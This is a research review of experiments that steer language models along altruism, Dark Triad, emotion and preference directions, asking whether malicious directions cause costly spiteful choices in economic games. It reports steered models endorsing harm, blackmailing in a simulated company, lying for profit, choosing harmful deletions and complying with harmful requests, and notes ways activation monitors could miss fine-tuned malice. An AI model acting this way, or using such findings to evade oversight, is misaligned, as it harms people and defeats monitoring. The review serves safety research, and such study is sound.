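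The costly punishment game is harder to explain this way, and of these games it comes closest to testing whether a model will pay to harm another player. Both players received $25 from a pool they were supposed to share equally, and then the second player took another $15. The model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15, a price of harm of 0.33. The game doesn't mention a later round, so punishing brings no material gain. A player with w below −0.33 would pay. So would an envious player with α above 0.5, because punishment narrows the gap from $15 to $5, and so would a player who thinks thieves should lose what they took. Steering Qwen towards forgiveness made it more willing to pay.

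A trait score would have gotten both the sign and the size of the effect wrong here. Using one judge for both the ratings and the choices is generally a weakness of the study, but it makes this result more credible. If the tone had biased how the judge read the choice, the two measures would have agreed, but they diverged.

Steering can also change what a model expects of other players. Sun and Zhang made separate vectors for expecting altruism and expecting forgiveness, then had Qwen predict how the second player would treat it. These vectors changed the predictions more, and more often in the intended direction, than the vectors for Qwen's own behaviour did. They conclude that the two kinds of vector are partly distinct. This implies that they also overlap, so a malicious vector might make a model both more willing to harm others and more likely to expect malice from them. In a game where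 both players can strike, the model might then attack because it expects to be attacked.

### Altruism features taken from the decision itself

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, derived their direction from the dictator game instead of from written dilemmas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and asked it to reply with only a whole number. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. Llama gave 49.1% of the money as a generous decision maker, 22.1% as a selfish one and 46.4% when the prompt contained neither word.

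They calculated the size of the gift from the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers. They took the ten most likely next tokens, discarded those that weren't valid amounts and averaged the rest. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "50", 0.2 to "0" and 0.2 to a word, the gift is

(0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.8 = 37.5

This is precise, but it removes refusals from the results. The model also can't reason before choosing, so the experiment can't show whether the model's words would differ from its choices.

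To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into components called features. They scored each feature by projecting the difference in activations between the two prompts onto the feature's direction, then repeated this for eight more pairs of prompts with different sums of money, synonyms and wordings. They kept a feature only if its score was among the 1,000 largest in its layer for all nine pairs and always had the same sign. The 2,048 highest-scoring features that met these criteria make up 0.024% of all the features in the model.

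A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the choice, so the researchers used patching to test which features did affect it. They ran the model with the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those from the selfish prompt, then did the reverse. They also grouped the features by the tasks that activated them. Replacing the 328 features most associated with multi-step reasoning tasks, such as arithmetic problems, reduced giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Replacing 327 features associated with quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the same size from the remaining candidates reduced it by 0.6 points.

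Zhang and colleagues also sorted the features by the words they make the model more likely to write. Features that promote strategic words such as "zero", "split" and "equal" had a large effect on allocations, but features that promote emotional words had little, even though about 90% of these were negative and at least one promotes "hate" and "hatred". A malicious persona direction that mostly captures hostile language might therefore barely change allocations.

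That evidence is suggestive at best. The word lists used to classify features are rough, since they count both "sorry" and "decline" as negative. A single match among the ten words a feature promotes most is also enough to classify it. Finally, the outcome was giving in a dictator game, which can't measure spite.

### Transfer to other games

To steer the model, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 features associated with either kind of task into one vector per layer. Each feature contributes the difference between its values under the generous and selfish prompts, so a coefficient of 1 changes these features as much as replacing "selfish" with "generous" does. With a neutral prompt, larger positive coefficients moved gifts towards an equal split, and larger negative ones moved them towards zero.

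The same vector changed choices in games that weren't used to build it. In the trust game, Llama invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% at a coefficient of 1 and 2.8% at −1. Contributions to a public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. These results are better evidence that the vector influences choices generally than the original dictator result, because a vector built from two dictator prompts might have worked only on similar prompts.

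The vector may represent a dislike of unequal splits rather than concern for others. Zhang and colleagues also asked Llama, as the responder in an ultimatum game, for the smallest offer it would accept, and positive steering raised that minimum. A responder with a positive w should accept any offer, so making the model more altruistic should never raise its minimum. With a minimum of 40, the model gives up an offer of 30 to deny the proposer 70. A dislike of unequal splits would explain both the larger gifts and the higher minimum, and would fit the fairness words that many of the features promote.

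In each of these games, the generous answer is also the larger number. Some features make the model more likely to write "0" and others "50" or "half", so part of steering's effect may come from changing which numbers the model writes, regardless of what they mean in the game.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this by steering the model on three short puzzles that also need whole-number answers, such as how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answers hardly changed, which rules out steering strong enough to override any numerical answer. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and a model that is confident of it may be harder to shift than a model playing the dictator game, where no answer is correct. A fairer comparison would be a question without a second player or a correct answer, such as how much of $100 to put into a risky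 investment. The researchers did steer the model on this question and on one about saving, but they chose these tasks because risk and time preferences may be related to altruism. A change in the answers could therefore count as transfer or as a failed placebo test.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, searched for features that affect cooperation without choosing a trait in advance. The main experiments used Gemma-2B and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the model answers "green" to cooperate or "blue" to defect. Chojnacki prompted the model with each of the 64 possible histories of three earlier rounds and measured the probability that it would defect in the fourth.

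The search covered 2,339 features active somewhere in the prompt, each steered in both directions, for almost 300,000 simulated games per model. Without steering, Gemma defected about 55% of the time. Adding a feature associated with sacrifice reduced this to 22%, and subtracting it increased it to 69%. Llama 3-8B defected about 70% of the time without steering. Its most promising feature was one for good and bad faith, as in "good-faith negotiations". Adding this feature reduced defection to 47%, and subtracting it increased defection to 75%.

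A feature's name was a poor guide to its effect. For example, defection was 47% when Chojnacki added a feature that responds to mentions of trust, and 50% when he subtracted it. The feature wasn't active on the game prompt.

The model answered "green" to cooperate and "blue" to defect, so features for those two words had large effects, as expected. Chojnacki also found that subtracting a feature for the environment substantially increased defection, and presents a similar feature in both the Gemma and Llama families as something the models have in common. But environmental text often uses the word "green", so subtracting the feature may have made the model less likely to write "green" without changing how it treated the other player. Swapping the colour labels would distinguish the two explanations.

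The same doubt applies less strongly to the sacrifice and good-faith features, which have no obvious connection with a colour. However, Chojnacki picked them after seeing the results for thousands of features, and some features with plausible names would probably rank near the top by luck. The sacrifice feature's effect generally didn't grow steadily with steering strength either, though the good-faith feature's effect changed nearly steadily for every history.

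### A gender direction with no clear effect

*Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) shows how easily an experiment can seem to steer choices when it may not. Ma gave Llama 3.1-8B a persona with a gender and an age, then had it play a version of the dictator game. In effect, the dictator started with $40 and the recipient with $20, so giving $10 left them with equal amounts. In about half the games, the model could also take up to $20 from the recipient.

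Only 571 of the 1,000 unsteered trials passed a check that the model had calculated the final payoffs correctly. The model gave $10 in 371 of these trials and nothing in the other 200. It never took money, although it would have gained by taking it in 237 of the 571 trials. Unsteered models that hardly ever take money for their own gain are unlikely to pay to destroy it.

Ma then took the difference in activations between female and male personas and removed its overlap with the directions for age, the option to take, and whether the players would meet. Ma projected the remainder onto the direction separating gifts of $10 from gifts of nothing, then added multiples of this projection, from −30 to 30, at each of 31 layers. In the first version of the study, this gave 1,891 experiments of 1,000 trials each.

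For each experiment, Ma estimated a coefficient for how much more likely female personas were than male ones to give something, regardless of the amount. The coefficient was statistically significant in 320 experiments and positive in 315 of those, including many in which Ma had steered away from "female". Its correlation with steering strength was below 0.05. Ma regards 284 of the 320 as successful manipulations that affected gender alone, and attributes the lack of a pattern to complex interactions inside the model.

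A simpler possibility is that steering did not change the gender difference. Without steering, the coefficient was 0.21, too imprecise to be statistically significant. If the true value were about 0.18 in all 1,891 experiments, roughly 17% would reach significance by chance, and nearly all of those would be positive. Ma found that 16.9% were significant, and 98% of those were positive.

Such a result would also fit the method, because Ma added the same vector whether the persona was male or female. Suppose the vector raises the log-odds of giving by 1 for everyone. Using the unsteered estimates, with the other variables at zero, the log-odds rise from 0.64 to 1.64 for men and from 0.85 to 1.85 for women. Both groups become more generous, but the difference between them is still 0.21, so a researcher who records only the difference would miss the change. A researcher who steers a model with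 a malice vector could make the same mistake by checking only whether the model treats wrongdoers worse than strangers.

### Why steering against generosity sometimes fails

The table shows the results for which the three steering studies with clear effects give figures.

| Game, model and trait | Unsteered | Steered towards the trait | Steered against the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, Qwen 2.5-7B, altruism | gives $15 | gives up to $55 | gives slightly less, then more at strong settings |
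| Trust game, Llama-3.1-8B, generosity | invests 16.4% | invests 43.2% | invests 2.8% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-2B, sacrifice | defects 55% | defects 22% | defects 69% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Llama 3-8B, good faith | defects 70% | defects 47% | defects 75% |

Steering towards the trait had the larger effect in every row. This fits the observation by Chen and colleagues that steering towards a trait generally works better than steering away from it. Part of the reason is that a model that gives $15 out of $100 can give $85 more but only $15 less. In the trust game, steering raised Llama's investment by 27 points in one direction and lowered it by 14 in the other, but the 14-point drop was five-sixths of what Llama had been investing.

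A low starting point can't fully explain why steering against generosity only slightly reduced Qwen's giving in the dictator game. Llama started the trust game about as low, and steering against generosity still brought its giving close to zero.

The source of the direction probably matters more. Qwen's scores and projections were about the same with selfish instructions as with none, so the difference between its altruistic and selfish answers mostly reflects what changes when it becomes altruistic. Subtracting that from a model that isn't being altruistic has no clear meaning. In Llama's dictator game, the word "generous" raised giving by 2.7 points over the neutral prompt, and "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. Llama's vector therefore seems mostly to reflect what changes when the model becomes selfish, which would explain why subtracting it works. This is an inference from Llama's choices,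 since Zhang and colleagues built the vector without activations from the neutral prompt.

The two vectors also come from different parts of the text. Sun and Zhang averaged over whole answers to moral dilemmas, so their vector includes the tone and vocabulary of an altruistic essay. Zhang and colleagues used the last token before a decision about money. Cook and colleagues built their control vectors from currency-trading prompts that also described a decision, and those vectors too moved offers in the dictator game in both directions.

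Dose explains the reversal in Qwen better than it explains the weak effect. Down to a coefficient of −2, steering against altruism did what it was supposed to do, and offers rose only beyond that, where the text was also becoming less coherent. When a model is already near zero, random errors can only increase its average gift. If strong steering makes it give nothing in 60% of trials and pick an amount at random in the other 40%, the average is

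0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 = $20

which is more than the $15 it gave before. No generosity is involved.

The two studies' coefficients are hard to compare. Both studies scale them by a difference between contrasting prompts, but Sun and Zhang added the whole difference at one layer, while Zhang and colleagues added selected features at every layer except the first and last. At −3, Llama's gifts were still falling, while Qwen's had begun to rise. Because the models, vectors, layers and ways of reading the choice all differ, the results can't show which difference matters most. The mismatch between Qwen's default behaviour and its vector fits the most findings, including the similar projections with and without selfish instructions.

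### What carries over to malicious directions

These experiments make it more plausible that a malicious persona direction can cause spiteful choices. Adding a vector or a single feature changed allocations or cooperation in four small open models, and Llama's vector worked in games that weren't used to construct it. There is no obvious reason why cruelty couldn't be steered in the same way as generosity, although safety training may make models harder to steer towards harm than towards kindness.

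If the explanation for the asymmetry is right, a malicious vector will resemble Qwen's altruism vector. Ordinary chatbots are harmless by default, so the contrast between evil and harmless answers mostly reflects what changes when a model becomes evil. Adding the vector could therefore have a large effect and subtracting it a small one. This would be a bigger problem for a developer who wants to suppress spite by steering against malice than for a researcher who wants to induce it. Subtraction may work better in a model that has already become malicious, as it did for text when Chen and colleagues subtracted the evil vector from models that fine-tuning had made evil.

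Most of these games don't let players pay to harm each other, so a model that becomes less generous in them may be selfish rather than spiteful. Subtracting an altruism vector is therefore not a substitute for adding a malicious one.

Only the costly punishment game and the responder's role in the ultimatum game let a model give up some of its own payoff to reduce another player's. In both, steering towards the kinder trait made the model readier to do this. Qwen punished more when steered towards forgiveness, and Llama raised the minimum offer it would accept when steered towards generosity. Neither study was designed to measure this behaviour, and each result comes from one model. But both games involve a player who has taken or offered an unfair share, so a model that gives more weight to fairness might well punish more. For the same reason, an increase in punishment under a malicious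 vector would be ambiguous unless the model also gave up some of its payoff to harm players who had done nothing wrong.

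## Steering and reading antisocial traits in harmful choices

Several experiments directly push models towards antisocial traits and record whether they then choose or endorse harm. In nearly all of them, the model loses nothing or gains something by causing harm, so a callous or greedy model could make the same choices as a spiteful one.

### Dark Triad features in Llama

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with sparse-autoencoder features related to the Dark Triad, which they selected in two ways. First, they had the model respond to 140 items from established personality questionnaires in two or three sentences each, once as a manipulative persona and once as a kind one. They selected the three features that best distinguished the manipulative responses: "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without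 consequences". Second, they searched the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and took the three best matches. The two sets had no features in common.

The model then rated its likely behaviour in 12 vignettes, answered 27 questions about its own personality and judged 20 moral dilemmas. The dilemmas come in pairs. In one version the harm achieves little (smothering a baby to avoid capture), and in the other it prevents something worse (smothering the baby to avoid death). A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as endorsing the harm. The table gives averages over five runs.

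| Condition | Vignettes (1–5) | Self-description (1–5) | Low-utility harm endorsed | High-utility harm endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Towards contrast features, weak | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% |
| Towards contrast features, strong | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Against contrast features, strong | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Towards label features, strong | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
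| Machiavellian prompt, no steering | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

Strong steering towards the contrast features made both the vignette scores and the model's self-description darker. Steering towards the label features changed only the self-description. Berg and Lulla conclude that contrast finds features that affect behaviour, while searching by label finds features that affect the model's self-description.

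The dilemma results don't fit this conclusion. The label features raised endorsement of low-utility harm almost as much as the contrast features did, and raised endorsement of high-utility harm slightly more. If endorsing harm in a dilemma counts as behaviour, the label features changed behaviour too. The claimed difference between the two methods therefore depends heavily on 12 vignettes that Berg and Lulla wrote and have not independently validated.

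Together, the three contrast features raised the vignette score by 0.77, less than the 0.85 sum of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32), although they report that the combined effect was larger than the sum. For a few vignettes, only the combination had much effect. For example, the score for leaving a useful misunderstanding uncorrected stayed near its baseline of 2.0 under each feature alone but reached 3.6 under all three.

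### Why the effect size is so large

For the vignettes, Berg and Lulla report an effect size of d = 10.62. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The formula divides the difference between two averages by the typical standard deviation within each condition:

d = (2.15 − 1.38) / √((0.05² + 0.09²) / 2) ≈ 10.6

The standard deviation here measures how much one model's average changes when it retakes the same 12-question test, not how much people differ from each other, as it would in a study of people. The unsteered figures are consistent with two runs that each totalled 16 points and three that each totalled 17, so the runs may have differed by only one point on one question. The effect size is the change in score divided by this standard deviation, so any consistent change looks enormous. The Machiavellian prompt raised the score about 4.5 times as much as steering did, but its effect size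 was ten times as large, at 107, because its five runs were almost identical.

Five runs are enough to show that the result is repeatable on these vignettes, but not whether it would hold on others. The effect varied a lot between vignettes. Scores on four rose by 2.0, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4 points, which accounts for 7 of the roughly 9.2 points gained across all 12, and scores on two didn't change. Even if the other six rose equally, the changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.75, so an effect size calculated across vignettes would be about 1 at most. That is still a substantial effect, but it is much less certain to carry over to new situations than an effect size of 10.62 suggests.

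### Ratings are not costly choices

The vignettes are weak evidence about spite because the person doing the harm tends to benefit from it. Three of the four largest increases were for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage, claiming credit for a team's work and leaving the misunderstanding uncorrected. Greed alone could explain all three. The fourth, for retaliating against a public insult, was from 2.0 to 3.4. This comes closest to vindictiveness, but Berg and Lulla don't mention any harm to the person retaliating. The person doing the harm also benefits in the three dilemmas where steering turned a refusal into an endorsement.

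The model also gave up nothing by answering. Its instructions described the task as a personality questionnaire and asked for one digit from 1 to 5. A vignette score is therefore closer to a self-description than to a move in a game, even though Berg and Lulla treat it as a measure of behaviour. By contrast, Liu and colleagues vary the price of punishment, so we can see whether the same model still punishes when the price goes up. We can't infer from a retaliation rating of 3.4 how much the model would pay to retaliate.

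Steering may also have changed what the model expected to happen after the harm. The feature for acting without consequences had the broadest effect of the three. On its own, it raised scores for retaliation and for ignoring bullying, and it increased endorsement of high-utility harm from 20% to 50%. Suppose a player would gain 10 by harming someone but expects to lose 20 in punishment. If steering removes that expectation, a selfish player will harm them even if its feelings about the victim haven't changed. A burning game in which nobody can retaliate would rule out this explanation.

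The model's answers to an empathy questionnaire also suggest callousness more than spite. Under strong steering, its score for callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73 out of 5, and its score for enjoying others' suffering rose from 1.25 to 2.33. If these answers predicted its choices, the steered model would mostly stop caring about other players' losses, and a player who doesn't care won't pay to cause them. But these answers are also self-descriptions, and the label features changed self-descriptions without changing vignette scores.

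### Harm that rises in both directions

Steering against the contrast features doubled the model's endorsement of low-utility harm, from 20% to 40%, when it should have made the model less willing to harm people. With ten low-utility dilemmas, that increase is equivalent to endorsing two more of them. The steering also lowered the model's self-rated Machiavellianism and psychopathy but raised its self-rated narcissism.

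Strong steering in either direction, steering with the label features, and the Machiavellian prompt all raised this figure to between 40% and 48%. One explanation is that almost any strong disturbance makes the model less reliable at rejecting harm. Some dilemmas may also have been close to the threshold, so that a small change in the rating would count as an endorsement. Berg and Lulla report no comparison with random features, which would have tested the first explanation. Without that comparison, even the rise from 20% to 48% under positive steering is uncertain evidence that Dark Triad features in particular increase harm.

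The result for deception is also less clear than the study's title implies. Besides the two deception vignettes, whose scores stayed at 1, Berg and Lulla used a sender–receiver game. The model sees the payoffs of two options and sends a trusting partner a message about which is better. Its answers were the same in every condition. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected the model against deception more thoroughly than against exploitation.

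However, the answers were the same even under the Machiavellian prompt. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended the second one. Since its recommendation didn't depend on the payoffs, the game is not much evidence of whether its willingness to deceive changed.

The vignettes are better evidence. The model averaged 4.83 under the Machiavellian prompt, or 58 of a possible 60 points. If both deception vignettes had stayed at 1, the total could not have exceeded 52. Assuming the model answered every question, the prompt must have raised its deception scores, while steering did not change them. So these features seem to affect exploitation without affecting deception, but the evidence comes from two questions.

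### Training on questionnaire answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models instead of steering them. Their smallest dataset has 36 statements from Machiavellianism questionnaires, each with the most Machiavellian answer. For example, the model learns to strongly agree that it is wise to flatter important people and to strongly disagree that honesty is always the best policy. Half the answers agree and half disagree, so the model can't do well by agreeing with everything. Similar datasets cover narcissism and psychopathy, and a fourth combines all three traits.

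They fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on each dataset, then gave them moral dilemmas and six rounds of a sender–receiver game. In three rounds, lying raised the model's payoff and lowered the receiver's. In the other three, telling the truth raised the receiver's payoff and reduced the model's by little or nothing. The table shows averages across the seven models.

| Training data | Low-utility harm endorsed | High-utility harm endorsed | Profitable lies (of 3) | Helpful truths (of 3) |
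|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |

The training data contains no dilemmas or games, so these changes go well beyond what the models were trained on. Models trained on the opposite answers described themselves as less dark than untrained models did, so the content of the answers mattered and the changes aren't just damage from fine-tuning. However, Lulla and colleagues report that fine-tuning did make the models worse at following general instructions. Their system prompt also asks the model to emulate personality traits, which may have strengthened the effect.

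None of the lies had a price. A profitable lie is what we would expect from a selfish player, and the rise from 1.03 to 1.62 under narcissism training needs no ill will. The rounds with helpful truths are more informative. Suppose the truth costs the model c and gives the receiver G. A player with weight w on the other's payoff tells the truth if

wG > c, which means w > c/G

A greedy player has no reason to lie when telling the truth costs nothing. The drop from 2.41 to 1.81 could therefore indicate something beyond greed if it came from rounds where honesty had no cost. But the results combine those rounds with ones where honesty had a small cost, and even when honesty costs nothing, a callous player might lie as readily as a spiteful one.

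These results also count against the idea that safety training makes deception especially hard to change. Training on all three traits made the models take 48% of their chances to lie for profit, up from 34%. The seven models include Llama-3.3-70B, in which steering had no effect on deception, but Lulla and colleagues report only the group average.

In the same study, Lulla and colleagues tested whether dark traits go with harmful choices in people. They gave 277 people personality questionnaires, the dilemmas, the sender–receiver game and several risk-taking games, then tried to predict each trait from all the other data. Two empathy scores, age and gender helped predict psychopathy, but none of the behavioural tasks did. The predictions for narcissism were worse than guessing the average for everyone. People's descriptions of themselves as callous or grandiose are therefore at best a weak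 guide to how they behave in these tasks. Without testing, there is little reason to expect a model's trait scores to predict its choices any better.

### Desperation, anger and pain

Steering with emotion directions can also change harmful choices without involving malice. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) discusses a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

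This effect on a harmful choice is large and works in both directions. But a blackmailer threatens harm to get something. In the earlier formula, desperation could raise m, the value the model places on its own payoff, without changing n, the value it places on the victim's. A desperate selfish agent would then blackmail more often but would still refuse to burn a stranger's money.

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these directions are emotions. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation for as long as the episode lasts. In their view, Sofroniew and colleagues have shown that Claude represents emotional concepts and that these affect its output, but not that Claude is in an emotional state. This distinction may not matter for predicting harm, as long as the direction changes choices, but it does matter for using a projection as a monitor. A direction for the concept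 of vindictiveness could be active whenever the model reads about a vindictive person, while a direction for the model's own vindictiveness should be active when the model itself has been wronged.

Tagliabue and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their pain direction, comparing conversations in which someone mistreats the model with conversations in which the user is suffering. The pain direction responded to the mistreatment but not to the user's suffering, and directions for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. A similar test for malice could compare a conversation in which another player cheats the model with one in which the model reads about someone else being cheated.

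In one button experiment, the steered 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had to press one of two buttons, one for a harmful deletion and one for a harmless deletion. It chose the harmful one 94% of the time. A callous model should choose each button about half the time, provided the order doesn't matter, so this result is harder to explain by callousness than most results on harmful choices. General confusion is also an unlikely cause, because steering barely changed the model's accuracy on factual questions.

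Tagliabue and colleagues mostly explain their results as a breakdown of harm avoidance. If that breakdown left the model indifferent, the model would also choose the harmful option about half the time, but something seems to have attracted it to that option. Spite towards other people doesn't fully explain this, because the steered models also chose to delete their own weights. An attraction to destructive actions in general would fit both results. In a burning game, a model with this attraction might destroy its own money as readily as the other player's, so including an option to burn its own money would help to identify this motive.

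Anger is closer to vindictiveness than pain is. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, built directions for anger, disgust and four other emotions from people's written accounts of events that made them feel each emotion. They then steered several small models in seven games, some set in business situations or in the strategy game Diplomacy. One is the ultimatum game, where a player who rejects an offer gives up the share they were offered.

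Steering changed choices, but the effects were inconsistent. Some models hardly responded, and others moved in the opposite direction from people who feel the same emotion. As described earlier, rejection has too many possible motives to isolate spite. In the escalation game, selfishness and spite can both lead a player to raise its bid. Two bidders compete for a prize and both have to pay, so a player who keeps bidding can hurt a rival at its own expense. Suppose the prize is 100, the player has bid 90 and the rival has bid 95. If the player raises its bid to 100 and the rival stops, the player finishes with 0 instead of losing 90, and the rival loses 95 instead of gaining 5.

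Steering also may not always have produced the intended emotion. Lin and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 models at one layer at a time and asked them to name their current emotion. At a strength of 1, anger became the most likely answer at 20 of the 88 layers they tested, but disgust, fear and sadness never did. In the games, they used strengths from 0.6 to 1.5 but steered a third of the layers at once, so the combined effect may have been stronger. Even so, where steering toward disgust had no effect in a game, it may have failed to produce disgust in the model.

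### A direction learned from choices

All the directions so far come from text about a trait or an emotion. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, learned a direction from what models choose. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, such as a mathematics problem and a request for a story, and recorded which task the model carried out. From thousands of such choices, they estimated a utility for each task, which is higher the more readily the model picks it over others. They then fitted a linear probe that predicts the utility from the activation x at the end of the user's message:

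predicted utility = p · x + b

Here b is a constant and p is the preference vector. Predicted and actual utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen for tasks outside the training set.

The vector seems to capture how much the model favours a task, not just the task's topic. When Gilg and colleagues told the model that it adored cheese, the predicted utility of tasks about cheese rose in line with the model's choices. To test whether the vector affects choices, they added it to Gemma's activations for the words describing one task and subtracted it from those for the words describing the other. As they raised the steering strength from its most negative to its most positive setting, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

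This method steers how the model evaluates a particular option, while persona steering usually changes the activations for everything the model writes. The method can therefore make the same model choose either task, depending on which one is steered positively. It can make the ordinary assistant choose a harmful task over a harmless one, although the direction itself is not specific to malice or kindness.

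### The same direction under different personas

Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma an evil persona, a man who enjoys cruelty as an end in itself. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each, and put a response that carried out the request into the conversation. They read the preference vector at the end of that response and compared the scores:

difference = score of harmful task − score of harmless task

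For the default assistant, harmless tasks scored higher on the vector than harmful ones, with an average difference of −4.52. Under the evil persona, with the same tasks and the same vector, harmful tasks scored higher, with an average difference of +1.15.

To check whether the vector just responds to the words in the evil prompt, the researchers fitted a second probe to the output of a separate model that only encodes text. This probe's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 under the evil persona but didn't change sign. The reversal in Gemma therefore seems to depend on how the model evaluates the tasks, not only on the content of the conversation.

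The vector's predictions also correlated weakly with the evil persona's utilities, at +0.243, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. A vector that captured only the assistant's preferences should have a correlation of about −0.146, because that is the correlation between the two personas' utilities. The result suggests that the personas partly share a way of representing what they prefer, although they prefer different things.

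The effect of steering also depended on the persona. Gilg and colleagues added the vector while Gemma answered open questions as the evil persona, and a judge's rating of its evilness rose from 3.1 to 4.9. For the default assistant, the rating stayed at about 1 at every steering strength. They conclude that the vector strengthens whichever persona is active.

Steering may have made Gemma more evil partly by making it less likely to refuse the role. In one example, the unsteered model refuses to play the evil character when asked what makes a meaningful life, while the steered model plays him enthusiastically. The same vector also made the default assistant comply with up to 65% of harmful requests, all of which it had refused without steering.

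### What this implies for a direction learned from evil text

The preference vector is evidence that the same direction in activation space can mean different things for different personas. A high projection onto it means that the assistant favours something helpful or that the evil persona favours something cruel, depending on which is active. If the same is true of an evil vector, a projection that predicts cruelty in a storyteller might predict something else in a negotiator.

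The usual way of building evil vectors might also leave out what matters most for a choice. The evil and harmless personas in the contrasting prompts are each doing something they favour, so a signal for "this is what I prefer" could be equally strong in both groups of answers. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures hostile content and the second measures how much the active persona favours what it is doing. If the evil answers average (4, 2) and the harmless ones (0, 2), then

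v = (4, 2) − (0, 2) = (4, 0)

The subtraction removes the preference but keeps the hostility, so adding v would make the model's language more hostile without directly making a harmful option more attractive. It could still change the choice indirectly, if the hostility led later layers to represent an evil persona that changed how the model evaluated the options. This is an inference from how the two kinds of vector are built, and comparing them in the same model would test it. If correct, the inference would help explain why words and choices can diverge, as they did when Sun and Zhang steered Qwen towards forgiveness.

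A direction learned from choices avoids this problem because the model makes all the choices as the same persona. It may therefore predict harmful choices better than one learned from evil text, though Gilg and colleagues didn't compare the two. The generosity directions that Zhang and colleagues took from the dictator game also changed choices in other games, which supports the same idea.

Other results from Gilg and colleagues make the idea less certain. The reversal under the evil persona occurred only in Gemma, and only when they read the vector after a response. When they read it at the end of the user's message in Gemma, or at either point in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but didn't reverse. The reading at the end of the user's message matters more for predicting choices, because a monitor has to work before the model acts.

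Fine-tuned personas gave mixed results. In a small Llama model that other researchers had trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, the ordinary model's vector predicted preferences at 0.25, about as well as for Gemma's evil persona. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the assistant's vector predicted its preferences at −0.10, close to useless. A vector trained on the sadist's own choices reached 0.71, so a direction could capture its preferences, but that direction was different from the assistant's. If training can create malice of this kind, a monitor built on the ordinary assistant could miss it.

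A vector that predicts utilities well doesn't necessarily steer choices well, either. Qwen's vector predicted utilities slightly better than the one Gilg and colleagues used to steer Gemma, but steering with it changed Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used ten pairs of tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain. Unlike Gemma, Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may weaken this kind of steering.

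Although steering with the preference vector changed Gemma's choices, removing the vector from its activations left 98 to 99% of them the same, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Gemma apparently has other ways to represent what it prefers. The same could be true of a malicious direction, in which case removing it would not prevent harmful choices even if adding it caused them.

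The tasks also limit what the preference vector can show about spite. The evil persona gives up a harmless task when it chooses a harmful one, but this is hardly a sacrifice, because its prompt describes it as disgusted by harmless tasks. The harmful choice also consists of helping a user with a request, and no other player loses anything. A direction fitted to these choices might predict which harmful requests a persona prefers without predicting how much it would pay to hurt someone.

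## How to test a malicious direction against costly choices

No published study or preprint appears to have steered or read an evil, cruelty or vindictiveness direction in a money-burning, punishment or allocation game, though someone may have posted such a test informally. The closest is the costly punishment game in which Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B along a forgiveness vector. The only punishment available in that game was paying $5 to remove $15 from a player who had just taken too much, so it can't show what the model would do to an innocent player or at a higher price.

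A direct test, which is still only a proposal, would have two parts. In the steering part, researchers would push the model along a malicious direction and record how its choices change. In the prediction part, they would check whether the model's projection onto that direction predicts its choices without steering.

### The choices a model would face

Each player starts with 100 points. The players meet once, anonymously, and only the model can act. These conditions remove envy, fear and strategic punishment as motives for harm. The model then makes four kinds of choice in random order.

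| Choice | What the model may do | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Burning | Pay 2 to 30 points to destroy 10, 50 or 90 of the other player's | Spite |
| Protection | Pay 2 to 30 points to save 10, 50 or 90 of the other player's from a loss | Concern for the other player |
| Pointless payment | Pay 10 points for nothing | Mistakes, or indifference to its own points |
| Self-destruction | Pay 10 points to destroy 50 more of its own | Attraction to destruction in general |

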